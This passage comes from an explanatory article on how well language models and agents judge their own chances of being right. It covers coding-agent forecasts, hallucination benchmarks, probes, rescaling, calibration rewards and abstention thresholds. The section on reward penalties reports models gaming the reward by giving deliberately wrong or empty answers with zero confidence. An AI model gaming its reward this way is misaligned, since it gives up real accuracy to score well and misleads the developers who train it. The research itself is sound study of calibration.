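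For each task, one agent did the work and another agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates before the work began, when the second agent could read only the task and the existing code. They collected more at three points during the work, and again at the end, when the agent could review the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In one version of the final review, they told the agent to look for bugs before it gave its estimate. The averages were:

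| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Claude's estimate three-quarters of the way through is the only average in the table that is too low. Across all the methods, the agents gave 62% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, but gave only 11% of successful attempts less than a 30% chance.

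In this study, agents that had seen the finished patch were, if anything, worse at telling successes from failures than agents that had seen only the task. Before the work, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. After an ordinary review, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. But the error bars are wide, because Kaddour and colleagues had only 100 tasks, and as few as 22 successes for one model. For GPT, the 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. The study therefore can't establish that the early estimates were better, and few of its scores are clearly better than chance.

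AI models may be overconfident because a tidy patch makes success look likely. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. An agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on finding the exact name of an internal setting. Another agent reviewed the patch, found the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

Doubt isn't always informative. Confidence fell during the work in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but by about the same amount whether the attempt was going to succeed or fail. Claude's confidence went from 31 points too high a quarter of the way through to 10 points too low three-quarters of the way through, while its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

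Telling the agents to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for a library website an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. The fix was in fact wrong. Reviews that looked for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

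For GPT, however, the bug search lowered the estimates by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so it didn't help to separate them. A standard statistical correction of GPT's ordinary estimates reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the bug search. (The corrected estimates have to stay close to the overall success rate, like Ann's in the first section, because GPT's estimates were hardly any higher for its successes than for its failures.) The search lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which is more useful, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

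Someone who accepted every patch that an ordinary review rated at 70% or more would have accepted 72% of the bad ones, compared with 45% if the ratings came after a bug search. Always forecasting each model's overall success rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores in the study were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 respectively, though the agents didn't know their overall success rates.

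In a smaller comparison, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about the other's patches as well as their own, so favoritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the results. Both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

### Looking back at finished work

People often become more realistic about their performance once they have attempted a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University that compared people with the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini (at first called Bard), and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. The tasks included answering trivia questions, predicting the results of football games and the Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches. People and chatbots were right about equally often, and both tended to predict higher scores than they got.

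People and chatbots differed in how they judged their performance after the task. Cash gives the example of people who expect to get 18 answers right, get 15, and then estimate that they got 16. The chatbots didn't adjust their estimates in this way, and some became more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4.

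The human result fits Moore and Healy's experiment, in which students' ranges for their own scores became much more accurate once they had taken the quiz. Attempting a quiz gives people some sense of how hard it was, but the chatbots' estimates showed no sign of this. However, Cash and colleagues collected their data over two years from models that are now old, and not every model shows this pattern. In the coding study, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were lower after it had done the work, though still far too high.

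### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis regularly tests new models on a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, argues that most benchmarks reinforce overconfidence by rewarding guesses. The questions cover business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Besides accuracy, the company publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

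hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

A model's hallucination rate can differ greatly from the share of its answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the best overall result, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 12/21, or 57%, although only about one in eight of its full answers was wrong.

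*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article from early 2026, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. It then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which is impossible under that definition because the two add up to more than 100%. Under the company's definition, the 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

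The most recent figures vary widely. The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and effort setting | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
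| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 2026 | 4% |

These rates measure how readily models guess, and are weak evidence of how well they can tell what they know. A model's rate would be 0% if it refused every question and 100% if it attempted every question and gave no partial answers, however much it knew. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the company's list, at 8%. The benchmark also doesn't collect confidence ratings from models, so it can't show whether a model that guessed would have reported low confidence.

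Rates can fall quickly when a developer changes a model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's rate dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Abstaining more often can't by itself raise accuracy, so the newer model must also have answered more questions correctly. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't directly comparable with these figures, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

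### Whether more capable models are better calibrated

More capable models are often less overconfident, but much of the improvement comes from being right more often. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared one large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on two benchmarks of computer tasks completed by typing commands. Before each task, the models estimated their chance of success. All three were overconfident on both benchmarks. In the table below, each average estimate is the success rate plus the overconfidence reported in the paper.

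| | GLM-5.2 (large) | Tmax-9B (small) | Qwen3.5-9B (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Easier benchmark* | | | |
| Success rate | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Average estimate | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| *Harder benchmark* | | | |
| Success rate | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Average estimate | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Overconfidence | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

On the easier benchmark, the large model was the least overconfident even though its estimates were the highest. The three models' average estimates differed by at most 9 points, while their success rates differed by up to 31. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

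Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, has to shrink as success rates approach 100%. A model that succeeds at 95% of its tasks can't be more than five percentage points overconfident on average, even if it can't predict which tasks it will fail. Users will see fewer failures from such a model, but its confidence may still not help them find the ones that remain.

Factors other than size also affect overconfidence. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work, was much less overconfident than the original. Kaddour and colleagues saw no clear link between scale and overconfidence in their three models, but the models differed in many other ways, and three are too few to confirm or rule out a link.

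The results on factual questions also show that capable models don't always hold back when they don't know the answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 on its index of overall ability, but their hallucination rates in October had been 11% and 50%. Earlier in the year, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that GPT-5.5 knew more than its competitors but gave wrong answers more often and admitted ignorance less often. Such large differences between similarly capable models probably come from developers' training choices.

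There is stronger evidence that larger models are better at judging whether finished work is right. Suvarna and colleagues had all three models review the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and pick the one most likely to have succeeded, so GLM-5.2 gained no advantage from being better at the tasks. On the easier benchmark, a random pick would have been right 42% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's picks were right 54% of the time, Tmax-9B's 55% and GLM-5.2's 65%. A perfect judge would have been right 85% of the time, because all 32 attempts failed on the remaining tasks.

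## Training a model to report how sure it is

Developers can train a language model to accurately estimate the probability that its answers are correct. Small models have learned to do this well on the kinds of questions they were trained on, but they do worse on unfamiliar ones, partly because of what their confidence is based on.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers get confidence figures from language models in four main ways:

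| Source | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. The probability of the answer's tokens serves as the confidence. | Access to the probabilities |
| Agreement | Researchers draw several answers to the same question and count how many match. | Several times the computing |
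| Stated confidence | The model writes a number, or a phrase such as "fairly confident". | Only a chat window |
| Probe | A simple formula predicts whether the answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. | Access to the activations, and questions with known answers to fit the formula |

No single source of confidence estimates is best in every setting. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that disagree about whether token probabilities or stated confidence work better, and finds that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even for the same answers. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested six models that screen content for safety, token probabilities predicted errors best for every model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with two other signals on 50 hard science questions, and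 the differences were too small to show which was best.

Asking a model to state its confidence is convenient but unreliable. Ghosh and colleagues tested small models' confidence in the same answers in three ways: with a number from 0 to 100, with five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and with a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The three methods should rank the answers similarly if they measure the same thing, but their rank correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or higher about 87% of the time, but chose to pass in over a quarter of those cases, even though an answer with a 90% chance of being right gains points on average.

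Probes can be much better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 trivia questions to fit a probe to Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers. The probe read the activations just before the final answer. On new trivia questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. On the much harder SimpleQA questions, the figures were 0.075 and 0.661.

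However, the probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer, not which of its answers were right. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.65. Picking the answer with the highest probe score therefore worked about as well as picking the most common answer.

### Rescaling confidence after training

The correction that takes the least work is to adjust the model's reported confidence without changing the model. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of a confidence q, ln(q / (1 − q)), by a number T, which developers choose using questions with known answers. With T = 3, a confidence of 95% becomes 73%, and 99% becomes 82%. *Platt scaling* is more flexible because it multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another.

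The second number can matter a lot. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so it can't fully correct a model that claims to be nearly certain but is usually wrong. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the tiny model Gemma3-1B from 0.687 to 0.262 on a set of science questions. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

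Both methods normally leave the answers in the same order of confidence, so neither helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven models. Brier scores improved by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four that had no special training for the task, but no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003. Even an accurate model's confidence may not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma3-12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, close to chance.

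Rescaling also depends on new questions resembling the old ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that calibration commonly gets worse under *distribution shift*, when the cases a system meets differ from those it learned from. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) gives an extreme example. It tested a probe that predicts whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar kinds of video and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. With the old cutoff, only 14% of its predictions on that benchmark were right, compared with 87% with a cutoff chosen for the benchmark. Choosing a new cutoff requires labeled examples from the new setting, which developers may not have.

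### Rewarding an honest figure

Developers can instead make calibration part of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

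Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise. The model therefore does best by stating p, its true chance of being right, which earns it p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

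Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If the model reports those chances as its confidence, the first answer scores 0.36 on average and the second scores 0.16. If it gives the first answer but reports 90% confidence, the average score falls to 0.27.

The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns −p × (1 − p) on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but left it with zero accuracy.

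### Penalties that make wrong answers pay

A logarithmic penalty is another proper score, meaning that honesty about any given answer still earns the most. With this penalty, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An honest model's average reward is then:

p + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

For an answer with a 27% chance of being right, this comes to 0.27 − 0.35 − 0.23 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1 = 0, so the model gains by giving up. The table shows the average reward for honest confidence under three penalties:

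| Chance of being right | Brier penalty | Brier penalty, doubled | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness would shrink this range but never eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The Brier penalty is at most 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness is enough to eliminate it. If the Brier penalty were doubled, a deliberately wrong answer would again score higher than an honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of being right.

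Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic penalty on a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options, each with its own unknown probability, and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, it soon gave invalid answers almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

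On ordinary factual questions, the same logarithmic penalty caused no such collapse, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with the Brier penalty. However, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that when rewards gave models an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, the models did exploit it on practical datasets, on some questions but not others. The paper also works out which rewards leave no such incentive.

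### How well calibration rewards work

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They then tested it on complete HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

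| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA* | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, with a second model to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| *Average of six other datasets* | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
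| Ordinary reward, with a second model to judge the answers | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little or no loss of accuracy. Unlike rescaling, it also improved discrimination. After ordinary training, the model reported near certainty about everything, so its confidence could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

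One question was who won an oceanography prize in 2018. The model with ordinary training named the wrong person and gave its confidence as 100%. The model trained with the calibration reward also gave a wrong name, but it added that the name was not well known in the field and gave its confidence as 25%. The calibration reward had not taught the model the correct answer, but the low confidence would have given a user good reason to check.

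The results on mathematics were similar. The calibration reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was almost the same as after ordinary training (72.7% compared with 72.9%). On datasets outside mathematics, it reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

An average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and it combines overconfidence on some datasets with underconfidence on others. On SimpleQA, the model trained on HotpotQA got 12% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.34. On a set of common-sense questions, it got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30. Because these accuracies are so close to 0% and 100%, the model must have been mostly overconfident on the first set and mostly underconfident on the second. It also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

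Researchers disagree about whether to train accuracy and calibration together. The proof describes a perfectly trained model but doesn't show how easy it is to train one, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the two goals conflict during training. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that any conflict was mild for their model. When they trained for accuracy first and then trained only the confidence part, accuracy was almost the same as with joint training (62.0%), but ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08 and AUROC only 0.53.

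Xi and colleagues used a probe to teach a model to report its confidence without reinforcement learning. They collected Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained the base model on the edited text. ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia questions and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other sets of factual questions. Training on labels based on how often the model got each question right produced worse calibration, even though those labels estimated its accuracy better. Xi and colleagues suggest that the labels vary in ways the model's activations don't reflect, so the trained model can only memorize them.

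### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models were tested on categories left out of training. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between their predicted probabilities and their accuracy was 0.73.

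But the confidence a model is trained to report could track either its accuracy or its consistency. Accuracy here means the probability the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how far the model concentrates its probability on a single option, right or wrong. It is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not that option is right, but its accuracy is 97% if the option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

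On questions close to the training data, confidence followed accuracy. On more distant ones, it followed consistency more closely. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

| Test questions | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (easy multiplication, after training on other sums) | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine (eyes, skin and physiology, after training on other specialties) | 0.81 | 0.94 |

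The medical figures show that consistency is a useful guide, since a model that knows a subject usually gives consistent answers because they are right. The model failed on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It was far too confident on many of these, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score from random guessing. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to basing their confidence on consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on medicine or academic subjects.

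In Yax and colleagues' explanation, a model can detect how concentrated its answers are on any question, so that skill transfers. To learn that it is often wrong about eye diseases, it needs a record of its answers about eye diseases. The order of learning fits this account, because the models began to follow consistency early in training and learned their accuracy on particular training questions later.

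The study used small models that answered without reasoning first. A model that reasons, looks things up or checks its work may have better evidence about its own errors, so the results may not apply fully to the strongest current systems.

### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent needs to know whether a whole task will succeed, which may take dozens of steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step the agent stated its chance of eventually succeeding, and a reward based on the Brier score compared that figure with the final outcome. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward:

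| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps, all attempts | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| AUROC, first three steps, comparing different tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| AUROC, first three steps, comparing attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

Much of the large fall in ECE came from the agent learning that it usually fails, which does not help it tell success from failure. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

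The gain in AUROC is better evidence, and it came mainly from the agent recognizing hard tasks sooner. Training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence at the first step from 0.56, which is barely informative, to between 0.64 and 0.70. But it didn't clearly improve the agent's ability to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Few tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

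A second environment, the text adventure game TextWorld, was a partial exception. The agent got better at telling attempts apart during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt.

Hathidara's results resemble those from Xi and colleagues' probe, which identified the questions the model could answer but was much worse at picking the right answer to a given question. Confidence estimates like these can help someone decide which tasks to give an agent, but they are less useful for choosing among several attempts at one task. Damani and colleagues did get slightly better accuracy, though, when they weighted a vote among answers by the model's confidence.

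### Errors a model makes every time

A model that has learned a false fact thoroughly will give the same wrong answer every time, and the token probabilities will probably be high. Unless its training covered similar questions, the confidence it was trained to report is likely to be high too, because that confidence follows how consistent its answers are.

Making models larger may not solve this problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between answers become much rarer, while errors that a model repeats stay as common or become more common. Repeated errors would then make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes. All four types of detection method in the study performed poorly on repeated errors. Detection improved when a probe also used the activations of a second model, because different models often repeat different errors.

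Unfamiliar cases are less of a problem when a model that doesn't know the answer gives varying answers, because its confidence can then fall along with its consistency. They are more dangerous when the model applies a familiar rule that no longer holds, because it can be consistently wrong. More calibration training helps only partly. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to give one confidence figure before reasoning and another afterwards. This reduced ECE on two unfamiliar sets of questions compared with the best method that gave only one figure, but the models' confidence still didn't match their accuracy. To find errors that a model makes consistently in a new field, developers need evidence from outside the model, such as answers that someone has checked.

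## Deciding when to answer, hold back, hedge or ask

An 80% chance of being right is good enough for a pub quiz but far too low for a drug dose. Even perfectly calibrated confidence isn't enough to decide whether to act, because the decision also depends on the benefit of a right answer and the harm from a wrong one.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose that acting gains G if it turns out right and loses L if it turns out wrong, and that holding back gains and loses nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the average value of acting is:

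p × G − (1 − p) × L = (G + L) × p − L

This is positive only when p is greater than L / (G + L), the *confidence threshold*. If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act because confidence is below the threshold.

An overconfident agent can apply this rule correctly and still lose, because its estimate of the chance of success is too high. Suppose G and L are both 1, and an agent believes that a patch has a 73% chance of working when the true chance is 35%. (Those were GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate and success rate in the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues.) The agent expects to gain 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 by submitting the patch, but on average it gets 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. If it had known the true chance, it would have held back and lost nothing.

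Overconfidence does no harm when the believed chance and the true chance of success are on the same side of the threshold for acting. Suppose an agent believes a patch has a 95% chance of being correct when the true chance is 80%. If a good patch gains 1 point and a bad one loses 1, the threshold is 50%, so the agent would submit the patch at either probability and gains 0.60 points on average. If a bad patch loses 9 points instead, the threshold is 90%, so the overconfident agent submits a patch it should have held back and loses 1.00 point on average.

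The value of acting can also be written as (G + L) × (p − threshold). When a misjudgment puts an agent on the wrong side of the threshold, the agent loses G + L times the distance between the threshold and the true chance, however far off its belief was. If the true chance is 35%, an agent that believes it is 51% loses the same 0.30 as one that believes it is 99%. Underconfidence also causes losses, since an agent that holds back from a patch with an 80% chance of working gives up 0.60.

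Ann, Ben and Carol, the three imaginary forecasters from the first section, show what this means over many decisions. They judged the same 100 answers, of which 60 were right. Suppose each submits only the answers whose forecast is above the threshold, and each right answer earns one point:

| | A mistake costs 1 (threshold 50%) | A mistake costs 3 (threshold 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: always 0.6 | +20 | 0 |
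| Ben: 0.9 or 0.3 | +40 | +30 |
| Carol: always 0.9 | +20 | −60 |

Carol's overconfidence is harmless at the lower threshold, because she and Ann both submit everything, but it loses her 60 points at the higher one. Ann avoids that loss because she is calibrated, but she can only submit all the answers or none. Ben does better at both thresholds because he can tell which answers are doubtful.

### Stating the penalty in the question

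Most benchmarks deduct nothing for a wrong answer, so the threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers choose a threshold t and state it in the instructions to each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points. With a gain G of 1 and a loss L of t / (1 − t), L / (G + L) equals t, so answering raises a model's expected score exactly when its chance of being right is above t.

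The deduction for a wrong answer is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which is a slip, because a deduction of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67% confidence.) *Answer or Abstain* (2026) sets the penalty for an error at 4 for t = 0.75 and 10 for t = 0.9. These match the 3 and 9 above because they also count the point that a right answer would have earned. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a smaller scale, with 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so the average score for answering is p − t. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

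Some school exams already work this way, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers who study hallucinations have also used penalties for years, but Kalai and colleagues want two changes. First, they want tests to state the threshold openly. If the penalty is hidden, a model has no basis for setting its level of caution, and whether a bold or a careful model scores higher depends on the penalty chosen. Second, they want penalties in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, such as the coding test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test does little if every other test rewards guessing.

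Ideally, the scheme's deduction for a wrong answer would match the harm the answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. The scheme also treats all errors alike, deducting as much for a date that is wrong by a day as for one that is wrong by a century.

Even so, a stated penalty could change which model looks best. The table applies the scheme to the two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA, o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) and the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong). It gives their scores per 100 questions:

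| Threshold | Deduction per error | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 |

With these results, o4-mini stays ahead only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.04 points. At the three higher thresholds, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would outscore both models. But neither model was tested under these rules, and both might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

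It is unclear whether extra reasoning makes models better at holding back. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, two early models that reason at length before answering, left more questions unattempted than comparable models that don't. It suggests they may have used the reasoning to recognize what they didn't know. Several later studies, reviewed in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), found instead that more reasoning led to more hallucinations and less abstention.

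### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

A prompt can easily tell a model the penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes one that offers 1 point for a right answer to a mathematics problem, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer. To get the best average score, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

Models often fail to decline more questions when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty step by step. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering, and on hard tests their average scores fell well below the zero they would have earned by declining every question.

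The wording of a model's instructions can affect whether it answers more than the penalty for a wrong answer does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but still strayed from the best policy. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. In another, an instruction to abstain changed the models' behavior more than the size of the penalty did. In a third, Llama-3-8B, a small model, answered very few questions when given an explicit "I don't know" instruction.

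The missing step seems to be comparing confidence with a threshold, since models do use their confidence in a looser way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 questions, then asked the same questions again and let the models abstain. It calculated the threshold each model used in practice, which is the confidence at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence predicted which questions the models abstained on, and the paper showed that in one model it also influenced the decision.

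If a model's confidence is useful but the model doesn't apply the threshold, a developer can add a few lines of code that read the stated confidence and withhold any answer below t. Scores in the penalty experiment improved when the researchers did this afterwards. The method is limited by the quality of the confidence it relies on. If a model gives 95% for everything, all its answers would pass almost any threshold.

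Developers have also tried to train a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt gives. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that varied the threshold during training and rewarded the model by the formula above, but the model didn't learn a consistent strategy. The researchers behind that attempt blamed the noise from training on the full range of thresholds at once. Another group argued that one model has too little capacity to serve every level of risk. Models trained for a single penalty have done better, but a developer would need a separate model for each use.

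A penalty also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the penalty gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its chance of being right.

### What abstaining costs

A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. Yona and colleagues estimated how many by simulating 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and giving each a confidence score. The scores were almost perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers often had similar scores (AUROC 0.71).

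They then withheld the answers with the lowest confidence until wrong answers made up only 5% of all questions. This also removed 52% of the right answers. The loss depends heavily on how well confidence separates right from wrong:

| AUROC | Right answers lost when errors fall from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Under 5% |

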